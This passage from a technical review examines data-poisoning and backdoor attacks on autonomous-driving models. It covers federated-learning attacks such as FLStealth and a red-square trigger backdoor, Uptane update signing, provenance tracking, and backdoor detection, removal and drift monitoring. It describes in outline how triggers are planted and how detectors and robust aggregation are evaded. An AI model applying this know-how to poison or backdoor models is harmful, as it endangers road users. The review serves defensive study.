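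Although attackers made up 10% of the fleet, their share of a round could range from 0% to 40%. A quick calculation suggests that about 30% of rounds would contain no attacker and about 4% would contain three or four. The trimmed mean in this experiment removed two values from each end, so it could not handle rounds with three or more attackers, and the chance of at least one such round in 30 is about 72%. A trimming limit that looks safe for the whole fleet can therefore fail in a particular round.

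FLStealth is an attack that tries to ruin the model while sending updates that look harmless. The malicious car first trains an honest copy of the model. It then trains a second copy to minimise

−κ × (prediction error) + (squared distance from the honest copy)

The minus sign rewards the second copy for predicting badly, and the distance term keeps it close to what an honest car would have sent. The constant κ sets the balance between these two goals.

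The Off-Track Attack creates a backdoor. In 30% of their images, the malicious cars put a red square, a tenth of the image's height, at a random position. For those same images, they bend the last five points of the correct path to the right. They train normally on their other images.

The table shows the final model's error, where lower is better. The last column shows how much the error rose when the researchers put a red square in every test image after an Off-Track Attack.

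| Server's rule | Error, no attack | Error, FLStealth | Rise with red square, Off-Track Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 3.11 | 342 billion | 0.33 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.16 | 3.3 million | not reported |
| Multi-Krum | 3.46 | 4.69 | 0.06 |
| FLTrust | 3.04 | 484 | 0.39 |
| Loss Defense | 3.03 | 3.03 | 0.19 |

Multi-Krum averages the six updates that are closest to their neighbours, whereas Krum uses only one. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server trains on data it trusts. Loss Defense leaves out the four cars whose models do worst on the server's own images.

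FLStealth beat every rule that judges updates by their similarity, as it was designed to. Loss Defense stopped the attack completely because it checks how well each car's model predicts, which is the one thing FLStealth cannot hide. The damage was also too obvious to miss, since nobody would install a model with an error of 342 billion, or even 484, in a car. The realistic harm from this kind of attack is therefore wasted training rounds, not crashes.

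The backdoor is more worrying because the model still predicts well on ordinary images. Loss Defense roughly halved its effect. Multi-Krum seemed to remove nearly all of it, but Garg and colleagues found in individual predictions that the path still bent when the square appeared. The reported average understates the damage because it covers all 17 points, while the attack moves only five. If all of the increase fell on those five, their error rose 3.4 times as much as the average in the table.

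Garg and colleagues also photographed a person standing on a road in Singapore, holding a laptop with the red square on its screen. The poisoned model predicted a path to the right, which was the wrong way. When they edited the person out of the photograph, the predicted path was reasonable. This is limited evidence that the square caused the error, because the editing also removed the person, and a person in the road might change the predicted path without any backdoor. A photograph of the same person holding the laptop with a blank screen would have shown whether the square was responsible.

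The researchers divided the images among the cars at random, so every car had a similar mixture of countries and weather. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. It also made defence easier, because images from real cars in different cities would differ much more.

### Steering and braking

A year before FLStealth, Wang, Li and colleagues' *Bandit-based data poisoning attack against federated learning for autonomous driving models* (2023) described an attack on a model that predicts the steering angle. The attacker does not know how the model works inside. In each round it corrupts the labels for a chosen range of steering angles, favouring ranges that did more damage in earlier rounds but sometimes trying others. Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem. The paper reports that the attack did better than simpler ones, including against defences. Because the corrupted range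 can change each round, a defence tuned to one round's attack may miss the next.

Kumar and colleagues planted a backdoor in a steering model, using a small coloured patch in the image as the trigger. They report that with one attacker among ten cars and no defence, the backdoor succeeded 93.58% of the time. The model's ordinary error on real street images was 0.097, compared with 0.107 when every car was honest, so the poisoned model would have looked better in a normal test. With five attackers, the success rate rose to 99.73%.

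Their defence reduced the rate with one attacker to 1.96%. Part of it compares successive video frames and removes suspicious images before training. In a federated system the images are in the car, so an attacker who controls the car's software could presumably switch that check off. The images used were also 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than those a car's camera records.

In *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (July 2026) trained ten agents in a simulated highway based on drone recordings of Interstate 695 in Baltimore. Each agent controls the braking and acceleration of cars between a leading and a following vehicle. It receives eight numbers describing distances, speeds and accelerations, but no camera images. Two of the ten agents were malicious. The table gives the share of more than 50,000 test scenarios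 that ended without a collision.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | SecApp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random numbers | 14.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Designed against median and trimmed mean | 15.0% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 100% | 100% |
| As close to honest updates as they are to each other | 12.7% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 100% |
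| Designed with full knowledge of the rule and all updates | 14.5% | 11.5% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 100% |

Each older rule stops some attacks and fails against others. SecApp, the defence that Zhang, Fang and colleagues propose, works in three steps:

1. It keeps an update only if more than half of all updates lie within a distance ψ of it.
2. It takes the mean of the updates it has kept and picks the one nearest to that mean as the central update.
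3. It measures how far the central update is from the previous round's result, and averages all updates that are no more than λ times as far away.

SecApp still prevented every collision when four of the ten agents were malicious, but failed when more than half were. The researchers also prove that, under certain assumptions and with fewer than half the agents malicious, training settles near a point where small changes no longer improve the expected reward. This does not guarantee that the resulting car will brake in time.

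The perfect scores depend on well-chosen settings. Under one attack, raising ψ from 1 to 5 cut the collision-free share from 100% to 34.6%. Lowering it to 0.1 cut the share to 82.1% with no attacker present, because the server discarded too many honest updates. The right ψ depends on how much honest agents differ, and these agents all trained on variations of the same highway. A fleet spread over several countries would need a larger ψ, which would also make the server accept more malicious updates.

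Zhang, Fang and colleagues also tested three backdoors. SecApp held their success rates to 2.9–3.5%, and the plain median, an older rule, held them to 5.6–9.9%. Neither led to collisions, so the median did nearly as well here. With plain averaging, the backdoors succeeded more than 80% of the time, but the agents also crashed in most ordinary scenarios, which any test would reveal.

*FedWM-Guard*, presented in November 2026, describes a subtler danger that nobody has yet demonstrated. Liu and Papadimitratos suggest that hacked cars could use federated updates to poison a world model like the one that erased riders in *BadDreamer*. The updates would leave the model's prediction of the next moment intact and corrupt only its later predictions, which the planner uses to check for obstacles. So far the researchers have published the threat, a proposed defence and a test plan, but no results.

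An attacker may need to succeed only once. Garg and colleagues observed that some defences cancelled the backdoor in a single round, but once the attack succeeded in one round, every car received the backdoor with the next model. Excluding the malicious car then does not remove the backdoor from the rest of the fleet.

### A cloud model as teacher

Cars can also take part in training by sending video to a cloud service that continually retrains their models. In *AdaptAV*, Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues (2026) built such a system for object detection. The car runs a small network with about 3.2 million weights, which takes 5 milliseconds per image. The cloud runs a larger one with 41 million, which would take 130 milliseconds on the car's computer. The cloud service uses the large network to label the car's video, trains the small one on those labels, and sends the new weights to the car.

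Uploading driving video is easier than supporters of federated learning suggest. One full-HD camera produces about 1.4 gigabits of uncompressed video per second, but ordinary video compression shrank a 286-gigabyte driving dataset to 4.2 gigabytes.

Both networks had trained on Waymo's public dataset. The researchers then gave the system recordings from BDD100K in four batches of about 9,000 images. The small network's average precision for cars, a score that accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, rose from 0.6% to nearly 60%. Most of the gain came quickly, with a drastic improvement after a single pass through the data.

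The low starting point makes the gain look larger than a fleet could expect. The same network scored 49% for cars on Waymo's images but 0.6% on the new ones, where it had practically stopped working. A carmaker would not have a model that poor on the road. The experiment shows that a teacher can help a student recover from a very large change in its data, but it gives little idea of what happens with gradual changes, such as those of a season or a new district.

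#### If the teacher is wrong

AdaptAV treats the large network's outputs as correct. On Waymo's images, that network's average precision was 72% for cars but only 45% for people and 41% for bicycles. This was much better than the small network's 17% for people and 18% for bicycles, but the large network still made enough errors to matter.

If the teacher never recognises riders on electric scooters, the student is trained on labels that leave them out. A student that used to detect some of these riders may stop doing so after retraining. Any test using the teacher's labels would count this update regression as an improvement. AdaptAV's best method for choosing images makes the problem harder to correct. It selects frames where the teacher detects an object appearing or disappearing, so a frame is less likely to enter the training set when the teacher misses an object in it.

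Someone could exploit this from the roadside by staging a scene that fools the teacher into giving it the wrong label. The attack would no longer have to do harm with a correct label. AdaptAV encrypts video on its way to the cloud, but encryption doesn't help when the camera has accurately recorded a misleading scene. Zhu and colleagues did not test a mistaken teacher or manipulated video, so the size of this risk is unknown.

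#### Models that adapt without a teacher

The closest evidence comes from models that adjust their own weights during use, without labels. The planner tested in Singapore regained some of its lost accuracy this way. An attacker can try to steer the adaptation by feeding the model chosen inputs. *Lethean Attack* (2020), an early example, used a sequence of such inputs to make a model forget what it had learned. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) found that a small share of poisoned inputs could do serious damage, which clean data only partly repaired afterwards.

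In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that earlier work had assumed attackers had too much power, such as access to the model's current weights or to other users' images. They removed those advantages and tested seven adaptation methods on small, artificially degraded photographs. Without adaptation, the model got 43.6% of the photographs wrong.

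| Adaptation method | Error without attack | Error under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.3% | 74.9% |
| CoTTA | 16.2% | 20.9% |
| ROID | 15.8% | 20.1% |

TENT adjusts the weights to make the model more confident in its own answers, whatever the input, so misleading images can quickly make it less accurate. CoTTA and ROID average the weights over time, which limits the effect of any one batch. Even under attack, they made less than half as many errors as the model that did not adapt. The danger depends heavily on the method, and freezing the weights can also lead to errors when conditions change. CoTTA was less resistant to attack on a harder set of images, where the worst attack raised its error rate from 62.5% to 72.4%.

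These attackers altered individual pixels and could see the model's answers to their own images, neither of which someone beside a road can do. An attacker who hacks a car connected to a shared cloud model might be able to do both, which makes a system that learns from many cars at once a more attractive target than a car that adapts alone.

### Research or production?

There is little evidence that carmakers train driving functions this way. Garg and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Toyota and Ford were "exploring" federated learning, but the work they cited was research on object detection and turn-signal prediction. It doesn't show that either company has installed a federated model in a car it sells. It is unclear whether any manufacturer has done so for steering, braking or perception.

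Parts of AdaptAV resemble production practice, such as Waymo's automatic labelling and distillation. But AdaptAV sends a retrained model back to the car without a separate safety test, and giving each car its own model would leave a company with thousands of versions to check. Regulators have also been wary of learning inside individual cars. Zhu and colleagues tried their system on a small shuttle, about three feet by six, which recorded roughly 14,000 images. They report that its error fell with each retraining, but the teacher model had supplied the labels, so the shuttle's model may only have come to match the teacher's labels more often.

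## What stops a poisoned model from reaching the cars?

Carmakers have good methods for stopping an attacker from altering an update on its way to a car. These methods don't help if the attacker has poisoned the training data, because the company then signs and delivers the corrupted model itself. To prevent that, the company has to control where its data comes from, or detect the poisoning in the data or the finished model. Both are much harder than securing the delivery.

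### How a car checks an update

A car can check a file of new weights with a hash, a short number computed from the file's contents. Changing one weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The manufacturer digitally signs the correct hash with a secret key and sends the hash and signature to the car. The car stores a matching public key that can verify signatures but can't create them. If the signature is valid and the hash matches, the car has exactly the file that the holder of the secret key approved.

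If one key were enough to approve an update, a thief who stole it could send anything to the whole fleet. Uptane, an open standard for vehicle updates, therefore divides approval between several keys and two servers. In NYU's *Uptane Releases V.1.1.0 of its Standard; Introduces Deployment Best Practices* (2021), the project reported that Uptane was widely adopted, including in Automotive Grade Linux, an open-source system that many carmakers use. *zk-ScalHard* (2026) calls Uptane the current industry standard. Neither source lists which robotaxi companies use it.

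One server, the image repository, stores the update files and signed lists of their hashes. Staff sign these lists with offline keys, which might be kept on a USB stick in a safe deposit box. The other server, the director, decides which car should install which file. It looks up the car's hardware in a database and signs an instruction for that car. This happens automatically, so the director's keys have to be online.

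The car's main update computer installs a file only if the signed lists from both servers agree on its name, length and hash. Smaller control units may be too slow for this and check only the director's signature.

Uptane's deployment guide also recommends requiring several people to sign. For example, three of four keyholders might have to sign the list of image hashes, and five of eight might have to sign the "root" list, which determines which keys are valid. If each of four keys had an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least three being stolen would be about 4 in a million. Real thefts are not independent, since one break-in may expose several keys, so the guide advises storing them separately.

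An attacker might also send a genuine but outdated file that has a known flaw. Each file therefore has a release counter, and the car refuses any file with a lower counter than the installed one. The signed lists also expire, the director's after about a day, which limits how long an attacker can hide a new update by replaying old lists.

The same protection can hinder a manufacturer that wants to undo a bad update, as Tesla did in 2021, because Uptane blocks such rollbacks by default. A manufacturer can allow them by never raising the counter, but then an attacker who takes over the director can also choose old versions. The manufacturer could presumably also release the old file again with a higher counter, if enough keyholders sign it.

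### When someone steals a server or a key

The table shows what an attacker could do to a car if the manufacturer follows Uptane's recommendations.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| The network connection | Block or delay updates |
| The director and its online keys | Choose among genuine files, including ones that don't work together |
| The director's keys and the car's internal network | Install malicious software on control units that check only the director's signature |
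| The image repository, without its offline keys | Delete or damage files, which cars then refuse |
| One of the four keys for the image list | Nothing with that key alone |
| A supplier's key and both servers | Install malicious software on the control units that key covers |
| Three of the four image-list keys and both servers | Install malicious software on any control unit |

A new perception network can ruin the driving of an old policy, as it did in Li and colleagues' simulator tests. If a manufacturer shipped the two networks as separate files, an attacker who controlled the director could pair mismatched versions of genuine files without altering either one. The director is also the server that normally checks whether files are compatible. Shipping both networks in one file would prevent this mismatch.

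After a theft, the holders of the root keys cancel the stolen keys and issue new ones. If the attacker had the director's keys, Uptane advises manufacturers to consider updating every vehicle by hand, for instance at a dealership. Staff can then inspect the cars, and control units that check only the director's signature can't securely replace its key over the air. If the attacker had a supplier's key, only vehicles with that supplier's software need the manual update. A robotaxi operator can do this work in its depots, but a carmaker with a million cars on the road would need a physical recall.

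### A valid signature on a bad model

Uptane's standard explicitly does not cover malware inside a trusted package or attacks on the systems that build and package the software. It therefore doesn't stop a poisoned model, because the backdoor is already in the weights when the manufacturer computes their hash. The keyholders sign the poisoned file, the records on both servers match, and every car installs it as an approved update.

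The deployment guide advises manufacturers to try each update on reserved vehicles first, but a backdoored model drives normally until it meets the trigger, so this trial can miss the backdoor. Checks on other outputs can miss it too. When Shuai and colleagues measured the quality of the video generated in *BadDreamer*, the attack that made riders in yellow disappear, the poisoned model scored better than the clean one (22.8 against 29.5, where lower is better).

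Update records are still useful after someone discovers the poisoning. Under Uptane, each control unit signs a report with the name and hash of its installed file, and the car sends these reports to the director. The company can then see which cars have the poisoned version, the kind of information NHTSA requested from Waymo during the school-bus investigation. The company also needs a safe version to install instead, and the previous one may have been trained on the same poisoned data.

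### Where did the data come from?

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who has changed it. Software developers already have tools for this, such as in-toto, which *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2024) describes as an extension of Uptane for verifying the supply chain. The owner of a project signs a plan that lists the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of the files they received and those they produced. A checker then confirms that the output of each step matches the input of the next.

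For a driving model, the steps might be recording, selection, labelling, training, distillation and packaging. If an insider replaces 500 clips after labelling, the hash of the training data no longer matches the hash the labellers signed. But a labeller who deliberately enters false labels and signs them leaves a valid record.

A company also needs an inventory of the outside data and models it uses. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) compares several catalogues of attacks on AI. One of them, ATLAS, by the American research organisation MITRE, has separate entries for poisoned datasets and poisoned models that attackers publish for others to use. It also covers model files with hidden code that runs when someone opens the file. A scanner may find such code but would not find a backdoor in the model's weights.

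The table applies these measures to the ways an attacker could poison a driving model.

| Route | Most useful measure | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Edited copy of a public dataset | The publisher's signed hash | Poison added before the publisher signed |
| Insider who edits stored recordings | Signed hashes at every step | False data from someone authorised to perform a step |
| Labelling contractor | A record of who labelled each clip, with spot checks | Errors that the spot checks miss |
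| Pretrained model from the internet | An inventory and the publisher's signature | A backdoor that the publisher put there |
| Supplier of finished weights | Signed training records and access to the data | A supplier that falsifies its records |
| Staged scene at the roadside | Almost nothing, because the recording is genuine | Nearly everything |

Provenance works best against outsiders and secret changes between steps. It does much less against people the company trusts, who also have the best chance of poisoning a commercial fleet. UN cybersecurity rules already require carmakers to manage risks from their suppliers, but a carmaker that receives only a model's weights has little to inspect.

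Spot checks can make up for some of this. Suppose a company sends random clips to a second team, which labels them again without seeing the original labels. If an attacker has changed the labels of 5% of the clips, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the attacker has changed 1,700 clips out of ten million, the company needs a sample of about 17,600 for the same chance, which a large developer could easily afford. The second team would still have to notice the difference, and relabeling wouldn't expose clean-label poisoning, in which the original labels are correct.

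Once the company has found one false label, it can use its records to trace everything the same contractor labelled and every model trained on those clips, including student models distilled from those models. It can then withdraw the clips and retrain the models.

### Looking for poison in the training data

Before a network gives its answer, it converts an image into a long list of numbers, called its internal features. A backdoored network may label a poisoned image "road" because of the trigger, and an honest one because of the tarmac. The features can show this difference even when a person looking at the images would see nothing odd. Tran, Li and Madry (2018) based a test on this in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*:

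1. Train the network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Collect the features of every image with the same label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which the features vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train again.

If a single feature is 0 for 95 clean images and 10 for five poisoned ones, its average is 0.5. Each image's score is its squared distance from that average, which is 0.25 for the clean images and 90.25 for the poisoned ones. The poisoned images are easy to find here because the clean ones are all alike, but clean driving images vary a great deal. If the largest variation is between snowy and dry roads, the test may remove the snowy images and keep the poisoned ones, which would make the model worse in winter.

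Attackers can also evade this kind of test. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) added some images that contained the trigger but had correct labels. The network then had to rely on more than the trigger, and the features of poisoned and clean images became harder to separate.

Developers also have to adapt the test before they can use it on most driving models. It compares images that share one label, but a street image may contain 20 objects with different labels, and a planner's training example is a path.

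### Reconstructing the trigger

A company that receives only a finished model can search for a trigger directly. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for the smallest patch that makes a classifier give the same answer for almost any image. For each possible answer t, it chooses a pattern p and a mask m, which determines where the pattern covers the image, to minimise

L(f((1 − m)x + mp), t) + λ|m|

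averaged over a set of clean images x. The first term is low when the model f answers t for the patched images. The second penalises large patches, with λ setting the size of the penalty. Turning a picture of a dog into a "car" normally takes a big patch, but if "car" is the backdoor's target, a small one will do.

Suppose the smallest patches for five answers cover 100, 110, 95, 105 and 12 pixels. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 0, 10, 5, 5 and 88. The median distance is 5. Multiplying it by 1.4826, the usual correction for comparing it with a standard deviation, gives about 7.4. The 12-pixel patch's distance of 88 is almost 12 times that figure, and *Neural Cleanse* treats anything more than twice as suspicious.

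The search is much larger for a driving model. A segmentation network, which labels every pixel, may use 19 labels. A backdoor could change any of them into any other, so there are 19 × 18 = 342 combinations to test. A planner has no fixed list of answers to test. Some backdoors also need an extra condition. The one from Zhang and colleagues, for example, worked only on red cars. The search also assumes that the trigger is a small fixed patch, so it could easily miss a trigger such as a delivery rider or two cars overtaking at once.

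### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Developers can also try to damage a possible backdoor without knowing what triggers it. In pruning, they run clean images through the model and switch off the parts that hardly react, hoping those parts serve only the trigger. Fine-tuning the model on trusted data may also erase the learned link between the trigger and the wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested both on their backdoored segmentation models, along with anti-backdoor learning, which removes examples with a suspicious pattern of training errors and retrains on the rest. The table shows how often three of their backdoors still worked, measured over the targeted parts of the image.

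| Defence | Car labelled as road | Road labelled as car | Pavement labelled as road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 98.4% | 93.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 1% clean data | 90.5% | 97.6% | 91.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 5% clean data | 62.0% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| Fine-tuning on 10% clean data | 52.9% | 58.1% | 56.3% |
| Pruning 10% of channels | 93.4% | 98.0% | 94.7% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 77.5% | 89.6% | 90.9% |

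Fine-tuning was the only defence that helped much, and it needed a good supply of clean data. It worked better on older attacks, reducing the success rate of one from 78.6% to 31.2% with 10% clean data. The danger of a 53% success rate is unclear, because it could mean that the model misses about half of all cars completely or about half the pixels of every car. In the second case, a planner would probably still brake.

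Pruning did almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a segmentation network spreads its response to the trigger over many channels and positions, so there is no idle part to cut out. They pruned only the final layer, though, and pruning other layers might work better. Anti-backdoor learning also lowered the models' score on clean images from about 0.63 to between 0.52 and 0.59. A carmaker would be unlikely to accept that loss to guard against a backdoor that may not exist.

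Carmakers already retrain their models often, which may weaken a backdoor. But if the poisoned clips stay in the training data, every new version can learn the backdoor again.

#### Detectors that look at one image at a time

Zhang and colleagues also tried three methods for recognising images that contain a trigger. A company could use these methods to screen stored recordings or, with enough computing power, to check a model's inputs in a moving car.

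- STRIP alters the image and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously stable.
- TeCo applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, and looks for unusual changes in accuracy.
- Beatrix compares patterns in the image's internal features with those of clean images.

The researchers scored the detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On Zhang and colleagues' own attacks, STRIP scored between 0.43 and 0.52, and TeCo scored 0.61 at best. Beatrix scored close to 0.5 on nearly every attack, and its best score was 0.66, on the attack that made the model label pavement as road.

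These methods come from image classification, where the model gives each image one label and a trigger changes that label. In segmentation, a trigger may change only the labels for a single car that covers 2% of the image. STRIP combines its measurements for all the pixels into one score, so the other 98% can hide the change. A detector that examined each object separately might do better.

Zhang and colleagues adapted the defences themselves and had an interest in showing that their attacks survive, so part of the poor performance may come from the adaptation. Even so, a carmaker can't assume that a detector that works on photographs of single objects will also work on street scenes. None of the six defences in the study used trigger reconstruction or had a mathematical guarantee.

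### Does data augmentation remove the poison?

Developers routinely expand their training data by altering existing examples or generating new ones. This is called data augmentation, and it may also weaken poisoning. If a trigger is a small square in one corner, for example, cropping will remove it from some images. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) reviews evidence that two common methods, Mixup and CutMix, reduced the effect of backdoors. Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. According to the review, other attacks survived such treatment, and the results are unpredictable.

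In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026) found that augmentation can make poisoning worse. They trained a classifier to tell two kinds of object apart, using 3,000 three-dimensional shapes made up of points. To poison the data, they deleted a random half of the points from up to 40% of the shapes of one kind and left the labels correct. In a second version, they trained a generative network on the poisoned shapes, then trained the classifier on the new shapes it produced instead of the originals.

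The table shows how much the poisoning increased the number of missed objects, as a share of all 600 test objects.

| Poisoned share of the attacked class | Trained on original shapes | Trained on generated shapes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12.0% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

Only 300 of the test objects belonged to the attacked class, so the effect on that class was twice as large. At the highest poisoning rate, the classifier newly missed about 12% of these objects after training on the originals and 35% after training on generated shapes. The generated shapes probably did more harm because the classifier could still learn from the 60% of original shapes that were intact, while the generator learned from both intact and poisoned ones and may have passed the damage on to many of its new shapes.

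Lazrag and colleagues present this as a study of autonomous vehicles, but the shapes came from ModelNet, a collection of computer-designed objects, rather than a car's lidar. They also report that the chance of disrupting a vehicle's decisions rose from 4% to 13%. Those figures come from a diagram of how a car's functions depend on one another, and the researchers set some of its probabilities by hand, so the figures do not measure driving. The experiment included no backdoor, and it replaced all the original shapes in the attacked class, which is more drastic than adding rotated or blurred copies.

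It is still a useful warning for developers of driving systems, who increasingly train on generated scenes. A generator trained on poisoned recordings can produce new poisoned examples that no attacker touched. Checking where the original recordings came from won't reveal a problem with the generator's output unless the records also cover the generator's training data.

### Training separate models and taking a vote

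All these defences may fail against an attack that their designers did not expect. A certified defence comes with a proof that a given answer cannot change, however the attacker alters the training data, as long as they alter no more than a certain number of examples. Levine and Feizi (2021) described a simple version in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. A poisoned example can affect only the model that trained on it, so it can change at most one vote.

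Suppose 25 models look at a figure by the road. Eighteen vote "pedestrian", five vote "cyclist" and two vote "no object". The attacker does best by turning "pedestrian" votes into "cyclist" votes, each of which narrows the margin by two. If the attacker corrupts six models, "pedestrian" still wins by 12 to 11. With seven, it loses by 11 to 12. In general, the answer is safe against r poisoned examples if

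r < (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

Here the right-hand side is 6.5, so the guarantee covers any six poisoned examples. It holds for every possible trigger. The median rule in federated learning limits the influence of hacked cars in a similar way.

Six examples is very few, though. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 50,000 training images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that at least half of the test answers would stay the same if an attacker added nine images. To guarantee an answer against the roughly 1,700 poisoned clips in *BadDreamer*, a developer would need at least 3,401 models that all agreed, each trained on only about eight clips.

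A developer could get a much more useful guarantee by dividing the data by source. If all the clips from one labelling team go to the same model, that team can change only one vote, even if it falsifies all its work. The guarantee for the pedestrian in the example would then hold against six corrupt teams instead of six corrupt clips. The method depends on reliable records of who labelled what. It also means that each model trains on less varied data, since one team's clips might include no snow.

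The proof also assumes that the models share nothing an attacker could have poisoned. Developers often start from a pretrained network, and if that network has a backdoor, all 25 models may inherit it and vote for the same wrong answer.

Voting is also awkward for a planner. If 13 models plan a path to the left of a parked van and 12 plan one to the right, averaging the paths would send the car into the van. The models would have to vote on a short list of manoeuvres instead.

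Finally, a car would have to run all 25 models at once. A company could instead train a single smaller model using their votes as labels, much as Waymo distills its large models into smaller ones. But the guarantee applies only to the vote, and the smaller model could still learn a backdoor from its training examples.

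## How can drift be detected in cars already on the road?

When a car's detector misses a pedestrian, nothing on board records the miss. During testing, engineers compare the model's output with labels that people have checked, but images from cars on the road have no such labels. Engineers have to infer errors from things they can measure, such as how much recent images differ from the training data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 works and found that drift is used as a proxy for performance because labels are often missing at run time.

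Some labels arrive later. If the model predicts that a cyclist will turn left, the car's sensors show a few seconds afterwards whether the cyclist did. A company can also pay people to label a random sample of recordings. If they label 1,000 pedestrians a week and the true miss rate is 2%, the weekly estimate will usually fall between 1.1% and 2.9%, so a doubling would soon show up but a rise to 2.2% would not. A rare condition may not appear in the sample at all. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore recommends using delayed labels alongside signals that are available immediately.

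### Comparing recent data with a reference set

The most direct signal comes from a statistical test that compares recent inputs with a reference set, usually taken from the training data. Start with one number per image, such as its brightness. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is

D = the largest value of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)| over all x

where F(x) is the share of images with a brightness of x or less. If 20% of the reference images and 45% of the recent ones are darker than some level, and the gap is no wider at any other level, D is 0.25.

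An image contains millions of numbers, and a network's internal features may run to hundreds. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole lists of numbers. It needs a similarity function k, which is close to 1 for two nearly identical lists and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two reference images, and y and y′ are two recent ones. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each set and 0.5 between the sets, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. If both sets came from the same distribution, it would be about zero.

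Chance alone produces some difference between any two samples. If nothing has changed, D exceeds 1.63 × √(2/n) only 1% of the time, where n is the number of images in each set. That limit is 0.073 for 1,000 images and 0.007 for 100,000, so with enough data a trivial difference counts as statistically significant. The formula also assumes that the images are independent. Frames from a car waiting at a red light are nearly identical, and a test that treats them as independent will raise false alarms far more than 1% of the time.

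In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), Lu, Wang and colleagues from Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company DiDi measured real shifts with a different test. They trained a network to represent each 10-to-15-second recording of a vehicle cutting in as 64 numbers, then trained a classifier to guess which of two sets a recording came from. The driving software version stayed the same, so differences between the sets came mainly from the traffic and the roads.

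The classifier could barely distinguish two weeks in the same region, guessing correctly 53.3% of the time when chance would give 50%. For two regions in the same week, it was correct 66.5% of the time. Doubling the excess over 50% gives a minimum for how much the two sets of data differ on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 0.07 for the weeks and 0.33 for the regions. A company entering a new region should therefore expect a much larger shift than it sees from week to week, though the study doesn't cover a whole change of season.

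Lu and colleagues also showed why a p-value, the probability that chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, is a poor guide to how much has changed. They created one small, local shift and one very large one in artificial data. The classifier test gave both the same p-value, 0.012, because the number of random reshuffles limited how low it could go. The classifier's accuracy differed clearly, at 53.1% for the small shift and 64.9% for the large one.

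In the road data, the researchers traced weekly differences to more U-turns on changed test routes, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that made the car slow down. They reweighted the first week's recordings to match the mix of scenes in two later weeks, and this predicted those weeks' rates of uncomfortable driving to within 1%. This is the pedestrian calculation applied to real traffic. It depends on similar scenes having the same average outcome in both periods, which would no longer hold after a new traffic rule or with a dirty lens.

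#### SafeML on street images

SafeML measures the statistical distance between recent data and the training data to assess whether a classifier is reliable. If the distance is small, the system carries on, and if it is too large, the system prompts a person to take over. In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist tested it on nuImages, a driving dataset with 23 kinds of object. They cut out the labelled objects, trained a classifier on them and calculated five distances for each class, including KS and the Wasserstein distance, which measures the area between the two cumulative curves.

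The classifier identified 91.1% of the test objects correctly on average. It did worst on barriers, at 76%, and barriers also stood out in the distance measurements. Bergler and colleagues attribute this to how varied the barriers looked. They conclude that a car could use the method to check itself for concept drift.

That claim goes well beyond the experiment, in which the training and test images came from the same dataset, so nothing had drifted. A relation between distance and accuracy across 23 classes doesn't establish that the distance for one class will grow as its accuracy falls over time. The method was also too slow for a moving car, and the researchers set no threshold for when a distance becomes too large. *Keep your Distance* (2022) addresses the threshold problem by calculating how many samples SafeML needs to detect a difference of a chosen size.

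### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

A distance between datasets needs many images, but a car may also need a score for the one image in front of it. An autoencoder can provide one. This network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from the list. The reconstruction error is

(1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the original value of pixel i, x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt value and n is the number of pixels. An autoencoder trained on normal driving should rebuild an ordinary road well and a strange one badly.

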